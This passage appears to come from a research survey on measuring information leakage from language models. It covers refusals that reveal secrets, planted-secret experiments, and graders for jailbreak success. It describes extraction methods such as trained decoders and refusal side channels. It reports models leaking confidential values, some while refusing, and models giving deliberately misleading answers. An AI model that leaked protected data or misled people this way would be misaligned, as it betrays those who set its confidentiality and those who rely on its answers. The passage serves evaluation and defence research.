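The larger limitation for measuring hazardous knowledge is the choice of target. In the tests of safety training, the target was whether the attack succeeded, meaning that an automated classifier flagged the reply as harmful. An attacker can learn from a bare refusal that the attempt failed, which is information about that target, without gaining any hazardous knowledge. A reply that gave half of a dangerous procedure in neutral language could count as a failed attack if the classifier missed it. The other two attacks come closer to a search for hidden knowledge, because the target was a text. But an attempt succeeded only if the recovered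 text had a similarity score of at least 0.80 with the original, so partial recovery below that score counted as failure. The fall from a thousand queries to a few dozen shows how quickly attacks succeed, but it doesn't show how many hints a novice would need to learn something dangerous.

### When a refusal gives the answer away

The theory so far assumes that a refusal reveals nothing. Research on databases shows why that assumption is unsafe. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara take a quiz and all get different scores. The quizmaster will answer questions about groups but won't reveal anyone's own score. Someone asks for the highest of the three scores, learns that it is 9, and then asks for the higher of Ann's and Ben's scores.

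If the answer is 9, the quizmaster can give it, because either Ann or Ben could have scored it. If the answer is lower, giving it would show that Cara scored 9, so the quizmaster refuses. But anyone who understands the rule can work out that the quizmaster refuses only when Cara scored 9, so the refusal reveals the score it was meant to protect.

*Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides by Shmatikov, gives an example in which one refusal reveals three secret numbers. The asker learns that the numbers add up to 15 and then asks for the largest. That answer would expose any of the numbers only if all three were 5, so when the database refuses, the asker knows them all.

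In both cases, the database refuses whenever the true answer would reveal a secret. This rule is sensible, but it leaks information because applying it requires looking at the secret. A chatbot can leak in the same way. If it answers "no" to every wrong guess at a lock code but declines to comment on the right one, its refusal reveals the code.

### Refusing without looking at the secret

The remedy is simulatable auditing, which Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2013) developed in *Denials leak information* from work they first presented in 2005. The auditor decides whether to answer each question using only what the asker already knows: the earlier questions, the answers given and the new question. The asker could therefore predict every refusal, so a refusal reveals nothing new.

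In the quiz, the quizmaster has to check whether the new answer would be revealing under any set of scores consistent with a top score of 9. It would be under some of them, so the quizmaster refuses to give the higher of Ann's and Ben's scores, whatever the actual scores are. This closes the leak but also withholds harmless answers. If each of the three players is equally likely to have the top score, the answer would have been safe two times in three.

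A chatbot that followed this rule would have to decide whether to refuse before considering what its answer would contain. It couldn't correct wrong guesses about a forbidden subject, because its silence about a right guess would then confirm it. It would also have to refuse questions it couldn't answer, since refusing only when it knew something would reveal which questions it could answer. When explaining a refusal, it could mention the general subject or the policy, both of which the asker can see, but not the particular detail that made the answer dangerous.

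This rule conflicts with common safety methods. A filter that reads a draft reply and blocks it for its contents breaks the rule, because the decision to block depends on the withheld answer. Safe completions also break it when the position of a gap shows where the important detail belongs. Experiments are needed to measure how much such gaps and blocks reveal in practice, since the asker has to notice the pattern and interpret it correctly.

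Simulatable auditing ensures that a chatbot's refusals reveal nothing extra, but its answers can still combine with facts the asker found elsewhere. Even judging what the answers reveal together may be impractical. Dwork and Roth point out that checking a history of database queries can take too much computation, and that for a rich enough query language there may be no procedure for deciding whether two queries together expose someone. Chatbots take questions in ordinary language, which is richer than any database query language.

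*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) treats refusals as disclosures. The auditor works out what each refusal reveals and considers it when deciding whether to answer later questions. This could allow some answers that the simulatable rule would refuse, but it requires an exact account of what each refusal reveals. That is feasible for sums and maxima, but nobody has an equivalent for a paragraph of English.

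### Two precedents from government secrecy

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, let US agencies classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it revealed an association or relationship that met the usual standards for classification and that the separate items didn't reveal. A joint leakage score also measures what a combination adds. But an official applying the order could see the whole compilation, while a chatbot's provider may see only some of the pieces that an asker has collected.

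The same order let an agency refuse to confirm or deny that records existed when their existence was classified. Lawyers call this a Glomar reply, after the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The journalist Harriet Phillippi asked the CIA for records of its efforts to keep the story out of the press, and the agency replied that it could neither confirm nor deny having any. Such a reply protects a secret only if the agency also gives it when it has no such records. Simulatable auditing puts the same condition on refusals.

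In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), a federal appeals court told the CIA to justify its refusal in a public statement, with as much detail as possible, before the trial judge considered any secret evidence. The agency had to do this without revealing whether the requested records existed.

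## Experiments with a planted secret

To measure how much a model reveals, researchers can plant a secret. They put a harmless value, such as a random word or number, into the model's prompt and tell the model not to reveal it. Then they have the model write something and pass the text to a reader, usually another language model, which tries to recover the value. Because the researchers chose the value, they know the right answer and how often a reader would guess it by chance, which is one time in two for a choice between two words and one in 100 for a two-digit number. They can also repeat the experiment with a different value or none. If the reader does no better than chance, it has extracted nothing about the value from the text, though a better reader might.

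### A secret word and a short story

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven models a secret word such as "violin" or "patience", told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. No story contained the word. A reader then saw two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one that matched a given word, so guessing would score 50%. In a harder test, the reader had up to 20 guesses to name the word. The researchers also tried a stricter instruction to avoid any theme or image that someone could associate with the word.

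| Model | Right story picked, told not to reveal | Right story picked, told to avoid all associations | Word named, told not to reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 27% | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 48% | 13 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 26% | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% | 1 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% | 0 of 30 |
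| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% | 1 of 30 |

The leaks were often obvious. When its secret was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

Scores far below 50% are leaks too. Under the stricter instruction, most models avoided the secret so strongly that the reader usually picked the other story. Reversing the reader's answers for GPT-5.4 would make them right 91% of the time. GPT-5.4's stories gave the reader about 0.02 bits of information under the milder instruction and at least 0.57 bits under the stricter one. But the reader has to know to reverse the answers. When Holtzman and West told readers to look for conspicuous avoidance, the readers beat chance on only two of the six models tested this way.

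The stricter instruction cut successes from 45 in 210 to 2 when the reader had to name the word with no candidates in mind, but it failed to protect the secret from a reader choosing between two words. Avoiding the secret can also give it away. Under the stricter instruction, Sonnet set at least ten of its 15 stories in a lighthouse whatever the secret, except when the secret was "lighthouse", when it wrote about a hospital waiting room.

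These percentages are less precise than they look. Each model's score comes from 420 trials, but the trials reuse the same 15 stories, paired in every possible way and shown in both orders. The paper's significance tests treat the trials as independent, so a few unusually revealing stories can count many times. GPT-5.4's overall score of 42%, for example, includes 100% on "entropy" and 0% on "bracket". The small differences between the top models may be due to chance. The main result is more reliable, because four models also leaked with two other lists of 15 words, at rates of 60% to 78%.

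### Length, form and model size

Short jokes appeared not to leak, with scores between 46% and 55%. Longer jokes, with several paragraphs of setup, leaked in four of the five models tested. Five-paragraph essays were about as long as the stories, but only Llama's clearly leaked, at 71%, apparently through its choice of topic. A story gives the writer many free choices of setting and character, each of which can reveal the secret, while an essay's fixed structure leaves fewer such choices.

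When writing short jokes, Opus used the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words and the same library joke for the other four. The reader in the experiment didn't know this pattern, so it scored at chance. If the split were stable, a reader who had learned it could narrow the 15 words to four on seeing the library joke.

Larger models leaked more. In Meta's Llama family, stories from models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no leakage, while a 70-billion-parameter model reached 84%. Google's Gemma 3 models went from 59% at 4 billion parameters to 83% or 84% at 12 and 27 billion. But by default the same model wrote and read the stories, so a small model's low score could mean that it reads badly. Reading ability does affect scores, since Opus matched DeepSeek's stories to their words 87% of the time, while DeepSeek matched its own 78% of the time.

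### Decoders trained on one model

A reader unfamiliar with a model has to rely on ordinary associations to guess a secret from its story. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) trained small language models, called decoders, to learn the patterns in a particular model's replies. They gave eight models random secrets of one, two, four or eight digits and collected replies to ordinary, unrelated requests. For each model and secret length, they drew 1,000 secrets and collected ten replies to each request. They trained the decoders on most of the secrets and tested them on the remaining tenth.

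The eight models refused all 160 direct requests for the secret. Each model received only 20, so one that gives in to one request in ten could easily have refused them all. Decoders recovered every two-digit secret in the test set from Opus 4.6's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies to other requests. With four digits, where a random guess is right once in 10,000 tries, they recovered 44% of each model's secrets. Opus's figure rose to 82% in a larger run with 50,000 secrets, in which later requests depended on earlier results. With eight digits, the best decoder got 41% of Gemini's individual digits right, against 10% by chance. Two smaller models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, showed no leakage at four digits or more.

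These figures are best cases, because Fairoze and colleagues report whichever request and decoder worked best for each model. That selection can't produce 82% where chance is 0.01%, but it could inflate smaller effects. The two-digit test is also easier than it sounds, because every secret in it had appeared in the training data and the decoder only had to recognise a pattern it had seen before. In the standard test, only five of the 98 different four-digit secrets had appeared in the training data.

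Two controls support the basic finding. When the researchers shuffled the secrets among the replies and retrained the same decoders, the decoders did at most two percentage points better than chance. When the researchers added other numbers of the same length to the prompt, the decoders could recover only the protected number.

The likely cause is avoidance, as with Sonnet's lighthouses. A model that will say anything except its secret eventually reveals the secret by omission. Across the eight models, those that avoided their secret most also leaked most, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Most of that correlation comes from the gap between models that leak and models that don't. Among the three leakiest it was 0.50, which is meaningless for three points.

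More forceful instructions seemed to increase leakage. On Opus, decoders got 64% of digits right under a long formal confidentiality policy and 5% under a one-line request. However, each figure is based on ten test secrets, and the decoders had been trained on a third wording, so some of the difference may reflect how well they transferred to these two. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked about equally under every wording.

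Most of the leakage in the main experiment came from numeric replies, and open-ended replies leaked almost nothing. A smaller test with 178 real user requests and a one-digit secret did find leakage in ordinary text. Even with every digit deleted from the replies, a decoder identified Opus's secret 61% of the time, against 10% by chance. However, there were only ten possible secrets, and the decoder had seen them all in training. *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* (2026) also reports recovering hidden information from replies that never state it, with success rates of up to 80% for models that handle both images and text.

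### The weak link with capability

The abstract of *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* states that more capable models leak more. This claim rests on an indirect comparison of eight models, which relates each model's rating on a public leaderboard to how varied the digits in its replies are, treating less variety as a sign of more leakage. The correlation is −0.81, but it loses statistical significance if either of two particular models is dropped, and the ratings come from a single undated snapshot. In an appendix, Fairoze and colleagues call the link suggestive and say it isn't evidence that capability causes leakage.

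Better evidence comes from one open model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, tested at successive stages of training. The decoder's remaining uncertainty about a two-digit secret fell from 2.91 bits before instruction training to 1.37 after the last stage. Together with the Llama and Gemma results, this makes some link between leakage and model size or training plausible. But the results also depend heavily on the test. GPT-5.4's stories were among the hardest to match to a secret word under the milder instruction, yet decoders got 99.5% of the digits right when the secret was a two-digit number.

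### Refusals that quote the secret

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, measured a much cruder leak in AI agents that handle trade documents, where some details, such as the name of the company receiving the goods, are confidential. They put a confidential value in the prompt, told the model to protect it, and sent requests designed to obtain it. Across nine model configurations, the value appeared in the final answer in 52 of 895 trials (5.8%). In 27 of those 52 trials, the model quoted the value while refusing the request.

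A judge who counted every refusal as safe would therefore have missed more than half of the leaks. Since the model simply complied in 25 of the trials, at most 870 can have been refusals, so at least 3.1% of refusals leaked the secret. The rate varied a lot between models. Three of the nine configurations never leaked, and a few of the others produced most of the leaks. An earlier version of the experiment, which Lee and Lee later reran in a cleaner environment, produced 39 leaks in 900 trials, 24 of them in refusals.

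A refusal can also reveal information about a secret without quoting it, as the theory of query auditing predicts. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) gave models invented personal records and a rule against sharing one person's data with another. He asked the same question about pairs of records that differed in one field. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3 32B refused to say whether someone had a mental-health diagnosis in 75% of cases where the person had one and 25% where they didn't. For most people without a diagnosis, it simply answered "no". If an asker initially thought a diagnosis was as likely as not, a refusal would raise the probability to 75%, which is 0.44 bits of impermissible information leakage (IIL).

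One-word answers leaked as well. The Swiss Apertus models were right 93% of the time when asked whether a person had a particular diagnosis, while answering "yes" every time would have scored 57%. A filter that searches replies for names and numbers would not block these answers. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 4 31B answered "no" to nearly every such question, which reveals nothing about anyone's diagnosis. But when asked whether the person was older than the user, they were right 81% and 96% of the time, respectively.

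### Clean answers with leaks in the reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested whether this reasoning protects private data as well as the answer does. They gave eight open reasoning models invented user profiles and told them to replace personal details in their reasoning with placeholders. Between 19% and 78% of the reasoning traces still contained private data, depending on the model, and most models used a placeholder less than 1% of the time. In a separate test, Green and colleagues forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens (words or word fragments) instead of 175. The share of answers that leaked no private data rose by about 10 percentage points, but the share of reasoning traces that leaked none fell by about 12.

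Otroshi Shahreza checked whether reasoning traces that leaked protected data came with answers that leaked it too. He sent 630 request variants to each of eight reasoning models. Depending on the model, 3% to 49% of complete replies contained protected data in the reasoning but not in the answer. Olmo 3.1 32B Think had the highest rate, but almost none of its final answers leaked, so a test of answers alone would have rated it among the safest. Telling models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning produced no significant improvement in any of the seven models tested with that instruction.

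A low rate on this measure can mean that a model leaks openly instead. Apertus 8B had hidden leaks in only 7% of replies because 79% of its answers leaked openly. The figures from *Leaky Thoughts* aren't directly comparable with this measure, since they count every trace that contains private data, whatever the answer contained. A leak in the reasoning helps an asker only if the asker can see the reasoning. Green and colleagues used open models partly because many commercial ones don't show their raw reasoning.

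### What carries over to hazardous knowledge

The planted secret is in the prompt, and Holtzman and West suspect it leaks because a model has to attend to a word to avoid it. Hazardous knowledge is spread through the training data, and a request for a story about an old man doesn't draw the model's attention to it. So these experiments give little reason to expect knowledge of weapons to leak into unrelated writing. A refusal to answer a hazardous question is closer to the experiments, since the user has just raised the subject.

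The strongest of these experiments also rely on changing the secret and running the model again, which takes much more compute when the model learned the information in training. *Deep Ignorance* came close by training models on filtered data, but this approach requires a new model for each comparison. Holtzman and West cite work by Cywiński and colleagues, who trained secrets into models instead of putting them in the prompt. This tests hidden knowledge more realistically, though a short secret is still far simpler than a laboratory procedure.

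A recovery rate of 82% for four-digit codes can't be converted into an amount of uplift, because a dangerous procedure differs from a lock code. It has many workable versions rather than one right value, and someone who has read it still has to carry it out, whereas anyone with the code can open the lock. Much hazardous knowledge is also partly public, while the decoder can learn about a random code only from the model.

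The lessons about scoring carry over much better to tests for hazardous knowledge. Searching replies for the secret word would have found no leaks in Holtzman and West's stories, and treating refusals as safe would have missed 27 of Lee and Lee's 52 leaks. Testers have to read the refusals and also score the reasoning wherever users can see it.

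## Scoring partial answers and how far graders can be trusted

A planted secret has one right value, so researchers can easily check whether a reader recovered it. An open question, such as how to bake a certain loaf, has many acceptable answers, so a grader has to judge how much of an acceptable answer the response contains. Some graders only look for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", while others add up weighted scores for each part of the answer. The scoring method determines which leaks a test can detect.

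### From refusal phrases to a graded score

The simplest grader searches a response for stock refusal phrases and counts everything else as a success. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared this method and eight other automated graders with human ratings of 1,361 responses. Five paid labellers rated how far each response fulfilled a forbidden request, and the team converted the median rating to a scale from 0 to 1. Phrase matching scored responses 0.48 too high on average, because a response can avoid refusing and still contain nothing useful. It also misses leaks such as "Sorry, I can't, it's my daughter's birthday", which it counts as safe because the response contains a refusal phrase.

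Classifiers that look for toxic or dangerous wording tend to score responses too low. OpenAI's moderation tool was off by an average of 0.76 on responses that the labellers rated above zero. Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that a harmful answer may use neutral language. This is especially likely when the answer is a list of stages or a confirmed guess.

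A language model can instead read the request and the response and give a yes-or-no verdict. Chu, Li and colleagues (2025) object in *JADES* that a full answer has many aspects, such as materials, conditions and steps, and that a grader asked for one verdict may base it on only one of them.

StrongREJECT, the grader that Souly and colleagues propose, replaces the verdict with three marks. A language model decides whether the response is a refusal (1 if it is, 0 if not) and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The program rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and calculates:

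score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

If the grader marks a response as a refusal, the first factor sets the score to zero, however specific and convincing the rest of the response is. StrongREJECT therefore can't register a leak in an explained refusal. All 27 refusals that quoted the confidential value in Lee and Lee's experiment would score zero if the grader recognised them as refusals. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that, under StrongREJECT's instructions, the grader must also treat irrelevant or non-specific responses as refusals. A general answer that narrows the search without giving details could therefore score zero too.

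The gate suits the purpose of Souly and colleagues, who wanted to expose jailbreaks that make a model cooperative but useless. For that purpose, a refusal and an empty answer are equally worthless. StrongREJECT had the smallest average error of the nine graders, 0.077. But its error was only 0.039 on responses that people rated zero and 0.196, most of a step on the five-point scale, on those they rated higher. These figures imply that people rated about three-quarters of the responses zero, so the low overall error mostly reflects success at recognising worthless responses.

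### Scores built from parts

JADES borrows a method from schools, where examiners award separate marks for each point that an answer should cover. It works in five steps:

1. A language model splits the request into at most five sub-questions and gives each a weight for its importance to the asker's goal. The weights add up to 1.
2. A model removes irrelevant sentences from the response.
3. A model matches the remaining sentences to the sub-questions.
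4. A model scores the answer to each sub-question as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, from "not answered at all" to "perfectly answered".
5. The program multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results.

JADES counts a total score of 0.25 or less as a failure, 0.75 or more as a success, and anything in between as a partial success. It has no refusal gate, so a useful sentence inside a refusal can earn points.

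LEAK, short for Level of Exposed Actionable Knowledge, follows a similar plan. Staples and colleagues divide an attacker's goal into objective components and give each a weighted score for how fully the response exposes it. They tried four ways of scoring the components. Language models did better than methods that measure how close two texts are in meaning, which were poor at telling malicious content from harmless discussion of the same subject. Across 41 components, the model graders were 80% to 98% accurate at telling components that should score high from those that should score low. The top figure, 97.56%, corresponds to 40 of the 41. That test covers only the two ends of the scale, so a grader could pass it and still be unable to tell a component that is a quarter exposed from one that is three-quarters exposed.

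### The decisive step in a bread recipe

Suppose someone asks how to bake a difficult loaf, and the grader splits the question into five parts: the ingredients, the quantities, the kneading, how to tell when the dough has risen enough, and the baking time and temperature. Each part gets a weight of 0.2. One model declines to give the recipe but explains exactly how to tell when the dough has risen enough. It scores 1 on that part and 0 on the others, for a total of 0.2, which JADES counts as a failure. Another model explains everything except that part and scores 0.8, which JADES counts as a success.

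Now suppose a novice can work out each of the other four parts from the back of a flour packet nine times in ten, but judges the rise correctly only one time in ten. The loaf needs all five parts to go right, and the chances are independent.

| What the response explains | Score from parts | Result | Novice's chance of a good loaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | Failure | 7% |
| Only how to judge the rise | 0.2 | Failure | 66% |
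| Everything except how to judge the rise | 0.8 | Success | 10% |

The novice is ten times as likely to succeed with the response that counts as a failure, but gets barely any help from the one that counts as a success.

The equal weights are a reasonable measure of importance, because the loaf fails if any part is missing, but they are a poor measure of help, which depends on what the asker couldn't have supplied alone. JADES also weights parts by importance. Chu and colleagues had two people check a sample of 98 sets of its weights, and the checkers approved 96. In one of the two exceptions, the model had given half the weight to a detail that the checkers considered secondary. Because the checkers were judging importance, their approval doesn't show that the weights match what askers find difficult.

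Setting weights by difficulty would require the same baseline as measuring uplift. Even then, a weighted sum would give each part a fixed value, when its value depends on what else the person knows. Knowing how to judge whether dough has risen adds 59 percentage points to the chances of a novice who has a flour packet, but adds nothing for someone who doesn't know what goes into bread.

### Comparing a response with a reference answer

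A grader can also compare a response with a written answer to the same question. Yang and colleagues tested this approach alongside other graders on more than 3,500 pairs of requests and responses. For each request, they collected a harmful reference answer, four other harmful responses and eight responses they classed as non-harmful: a refusal, a warning, a redirection to something safer, three answers to unrelated requests, a repetition of the request, and an empty affirmation such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with no guide after it. The researchers gave graders credit for scoring the harmful responses above the others.

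ROUGE-1 recall, a simple measure of the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response, outperformed every language model, scoring 0.823 out of 1. The best prompted model, GPT-4o with StrongREJECT's instructions, scored 0.750. The models' main weakness was overrating vague agreement. With instructions from JailbreakBench, a widely used set of jailbreak tests, GPT-4o gave empty affirmations an average harmfulness score of 0.961 out of 1, even though it was instructed to count such replies as safe. Graders that give higher scores for a cooperative tone will overrate empty promises and may also underrate useful hints that come with a refusal.

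Many of the reference answers came from an uncensored model, so this method resembles comparing a restricted model's response with a helpful-only model's. That comparison is attractive for measuring leakage because it shows what the restricted model left out, but counting shared words is too crude a way to make it. A bread recipe that gives the oven temperature as 120 degrees instead of 220 would score high, since only one word differs from the reference, and a single decisive sentence would score low for matching so little of it.

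The test set also can't show whether a grader detects leaks in refusals. Yang and colleagues define a response as harmful if any part of it gives relevant, useful and unsafe help, which would cover a refusal that contains a real hint. But the test set labels every refusal, warning and redirection non-harmful, so a grader that correctly flagged a hint in one of them would lose credit.

A reference can also be a set of written guidelines for each question. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, describe a method of this kind, GuidedBench, which reduced the variance between graders by at least 76%. Guidelines could identify the decisive step of a recipe for the grader, but whoever writes them must already know which step that is.

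### Different graders, different rates

Mu compared six automated graders on 730 responses that people had already labelled. Of these, 400 came from Chu and colleagues, and 330 came from JailMeter-Eva, a set that excludes refusals. Five of the graders ran on the same language model, so differences between them came from their methods. The sixth, HarmBench, used its own trained classifier. JADES agreed with the human labels most often, on 92.3% of the Chu set and 95.2% of JailMeter-Eva. StrongREJECT came next, with 89.5% and 93.0%.

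High agreement can be misleading when most responses belong to one class. JailbreakBench's grader matched the human labels on 85.5% of the second set, but labeling every response a failure would have matched 78%. About a third of the responses the grader labeled successes were failures according to the human labels.

A grader's accuracy depends on the underlying model as well as the method. Chu and colleagues reported that JADES agreed with people on 98.5% of the same 400 responses when it ran on GPT-4o, so its error rate was about five times as high when it ran on Mu's model. When they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 for every step except splitting up the question, JADES gave the same yes-or-no verdict only about 61% of the time, apparently because GPT-4.1 often declined to handle the harmful text. With GPT-4o-mini, the figure was 97%.

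Chu and colleagues built both JADES and the first set of responses, so that set could have favoured their grader in Mu's comparison. But JADES also did best on the second set, which came from the developers of a rival grader.

Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, found much larger differences between graders. She gave eight language models the same instructions and had them label the same responses as refusal, evasive, compliant or gibberish. In the first set of 900 responses, the share labelled compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8% across graders. In the second set, the highest share was 19.9%, and one grader, Llama-3.1-8B, labelled no responses compliant. Among the other seven graders, the highest share was 22 times the lowest.

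Llama-3.1-8B nevertheless agreed with Bin Safi's reference grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78.0% of the second set. A grader that labelled everything a refusal would have agreed on 71.6%, so the overall agreement is weak evidence of how well Llama recognised compliance.

The small graders labelled most of the missing compliant responses evasive. Of the 152 responses in the first set that the reference grader labelled compliant, gemma-2-9b-it labelled 137 evasive. The instructions define evasive responses as those that deflect into fiction, general overviews or disclaimers, and many jailbreaks ask for a harmful answer in one of these forms. The small graders seem to have judged form, although the instructions were to judge substance. The reference grader labelled 26 fictional responses in the first set compliant, but neither Llama-3.1-8B nor gemma-2-9b-it labelled any of them compliant.

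Without the three smallest graders, the highest compliance rate was only 2.0 times the lowest in the first set and 2.7 times in the second. But size alone doesn't explain the failure, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b labelled slightly more responses compliant than the much larger gpt-oss-120b. Bin Safi recommends publishing how often each grader uses each label, which makes it easy to spot a grader that labels almost no responses compliant.

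Rates also depend on how the rules treat redirections. When someone asks how to steal card data and the model explains how to protect it, the response could count as a refusal or as evasive. Counting these responses as evasive raised one grader's share of non-refusals by 8.9 percentage points. If a study reports only the refusal rate, a change in the rules could therefore look like a change in the model.

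A grader's labels are more reliable for estimating how often a model complies than for deciding whether a particular refusal leaked information. Bin Safi had the reference grader label every response three times, and the labels differed for 12.1% of responses in the first set and 9.9% in the second. But the share labelled compliant varied by less than a percentage point between passes, because the changes largely cancelled out.

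### What happens to "partial"

Few of these studies test how well graders recognise partial answers. Mu counts partial successes as successes, so high accuracy shows only that graders can tell failures from at least partial successes. Wu and colleagues use the same 400 labelled responses but leave out the 138 that people had called partial, so high accuracy shows only that graders can tell failures from full successes.

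Chu and colleagues report the three classes separately. JADES matched human grades on 86.3% of the responses and recognised 133 of the 138 partial successes. But it also graded 48 of the 117 full successes as partial, so people judged about a quarter of the responses in its partial class to be complete answers. Chu and colleagues suggest that JADES grades more strictly than people do, and they consider this bias conservative and of little practical harm. For measuring hazardous knowledge, however, underrating complete answers is the more dangerous error.

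The same bias affects their best-known result, that most successful jailbreaks succeed only partly. For one attack on GPT-4, JADES classed 62% of the responses as partial successes and 10% as full successes. If it misses full successes at the same rate there as in the labelled set, the true share of full successes is nearer 17%. Partial successes would still make up most of the 72% of responses that succeeded at least partly, though by a smaller margin.

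The 400 labels are reasonably consistent. Three people labelled each response, and their agreement was 0.823 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But that figure covers all three classes, and refusals may have been much easier to agree on than partial answers.

Agreement was much lower in Bin Safi's human check, which directly examined the middle class, "evasive". Two people independently labelled two sets of about 40 responses and agreed with each other 85.0% and 78.9% of the time. However, among responses that the reference grader had called evasive, the human label matched the grader's only 48.7% of the time in the first set and 42.5% in the second. One annotator reviewed 39 such responses in the first set and judged that 13, or a third, had fully complied by giving the asker what they wanted, 16 had answered a different question,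 7 were nonsense and only 3 had partly answered. The annotators were told to count information as given even if it was common knowledge, so these 13 responses may not have provided any uplift.

The labels left little room for a partial leak. Evasive responses had to contain no actionable harmful details, and compliant ones had to provide the requested information. A response with only one decisive detail fits neither definition. The human annotators could choose "partly", but only for responses that contained nothing usable.

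Language models can be less reliable graders on finer numerical scales. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) changed responses in ways that should not affect the grade, such as paraphrasing them or adding blank lines, and checked whether four language models still gave the expected grade. The models did so more reliably when judging whether responses were harmful, which was mostly a yes-or-no decision, than when marking student essays from 1 to 6. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected mark to only 40% of the paraphrased essays. On two of the three benchmarks where the team tested both kinds of change, changing the layout reduced reliability more than changing the wording.

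Those results come from ten essays per test, so 40% means four essays, and a mark that is off by one counts as wrong. On average, the four graders missed the expected mark by only 0.23 to 0.48 points, and their marks correlated strongly with the expected ones. Graded scores may therefore be good enough to show that one model leaks more than another, even when individual scores are unreliable.

In a further test, the team altered 16 records of AI agents at work so that each contained a rule violation. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of them, and the other three models caught 14 each. Graders could just as easily miss a leak in a long, otherwise acceptable response.

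### True hints and false ones

A hint helps someone only if it is true, and most graders don't check whether it is. StrongREJECT rewards responses for being specific and convincing, so a false answer can score well. Wu and colleagues tested graders on 154 responses in which models gave deliberately inaccurate answers instead of refusing. They also built a harmless test from 137 wikiHow guides. For each guide, they made one version with the steps in a different but workable order and another with the steps in an order that couldn't work. A good grader should change its verdict only for the unworkable version.

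| Grader | Inaccurate answers counted as successes | Verdicts changed by a workable order | Verdicts changed by an unworkable order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, yes or no | 57.8% | 26.6% | 71.9% |
| Language model with web search | 57.1% | 13.3% | 81.7% |
| StrongREJECT | 95.5% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| JADES | 79.2% | 10.5% | 15.8% |
| JADES with fact-checking | 81.8% | 7.8% | 16.9% |
| SEAV | 42.2% | 9.6% | 61.0% |

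SEAV, Wu and colleagues' own method, splits a response into steps, searches the web for evidence on each, works out which steps depend on which, and scores whether someone could follow the procedure. It passed the fewest inaccurate answers, but still passed more than two in five of them. StrongREJECT and JADES, the two most accurate graders in Mu's comparison, did worst because they give high scores to responses that look like good answers, and the inaccurate answers were written to look like good ones.

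These figures probably overstate how badly the graders did. Wu and colleagues assumed the 154 answers were inaccurate, without checking each one, because the models had chosen to mislead. An answer with one false step may also contain several true ones, and a grader that gives credit for those isn't wrong to count them as partial leakage. SEAV also passed only 18.2% of the inaccurate answers when it ran on a different model with a different search tool.

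The plain language model with web search comes close to SEAV, which the paper describes as the only grader that reliably detects an unworkable order without also reacting to harmless changes. The model changed a larger percentage of its verdicts than SEAV when the order was unworkable, and only a slightly larger percentage when it was workable. These percentages cover only the guides that each grader had accepted in their original order, which was 60 of the 137 for the model with web search and 136 for SEAV.

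Checking facts online seems to help graders in some cases but not others. When Chu and colleagues added a fact-checker to JADES, its agreement with human labels rose from 85% to 97% on 200 responses to questions with short, definite answers. The same kind of addition made no improvement in Wu and colleagues' test. One likely reason is that Chu and colleagues took their correct answers from Wikipedia, where their fact-checker also looked. A model's help would matter most for hazardous details that are hard to find online, and a web search is least likely to confirm or refute those details.

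Details can also be missing instead of false. When Wu and colleagues reviewed a sample of the how-to guides that SEAV had accepted, they found vague instructions such as "tighten until secure". Such a step is correct and in the right place, but it teaches little to someone who doesn't already know how tight is secure.

Human graders without specialist knowledge face the same difficulty as automated ones. Souly and colleagues hired labellers through a data-labelling company, and Bin Safi used volunteers, telling them they needed no knowledge of the project. Souly and colleagues made the task manageable by choosing questions that anyone with internet access could answer well within an hour. This also made the questions safe to publish, but it excluded the hardest knowledge to find.

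A reference answer can make up for some of a grader's missing expertise. When Chu and colleagues gave two people the correct answers for the 200 fact-checking responses, the two agreed on every label. For hazardous knowledge, however, an expert would have to write the reference answers, and more complete answers would be more dangerous to share with graders.

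## What models give away in general answers and explained refusals

Grading partial answers became more important in 2025, when OpenAI began training models to give them on purpose. OpenAI had trained earlier models, such as o3, to judge the request and then either comply in full or refuse. According to Yuan and colleagues, this made safety depend too much on wording. In one of their examples, o3 fully answers a neutrally worded request for technical details but refuses a more suspiciously worded request for the same details. For GPT-5, OpenAI based the training on the safety of the answer instead.

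### How safe-completion training works

In the first of two training stages, the model learns from sample answers to choose between three response modes. If the request is harmless, it answers directly. If the policy restricts the subject without banning it, the model gives a safe completion, limited to general guidance. If it can't safely help even in part, it refuses, gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. Partial leakage can occur in either of the last two modes.

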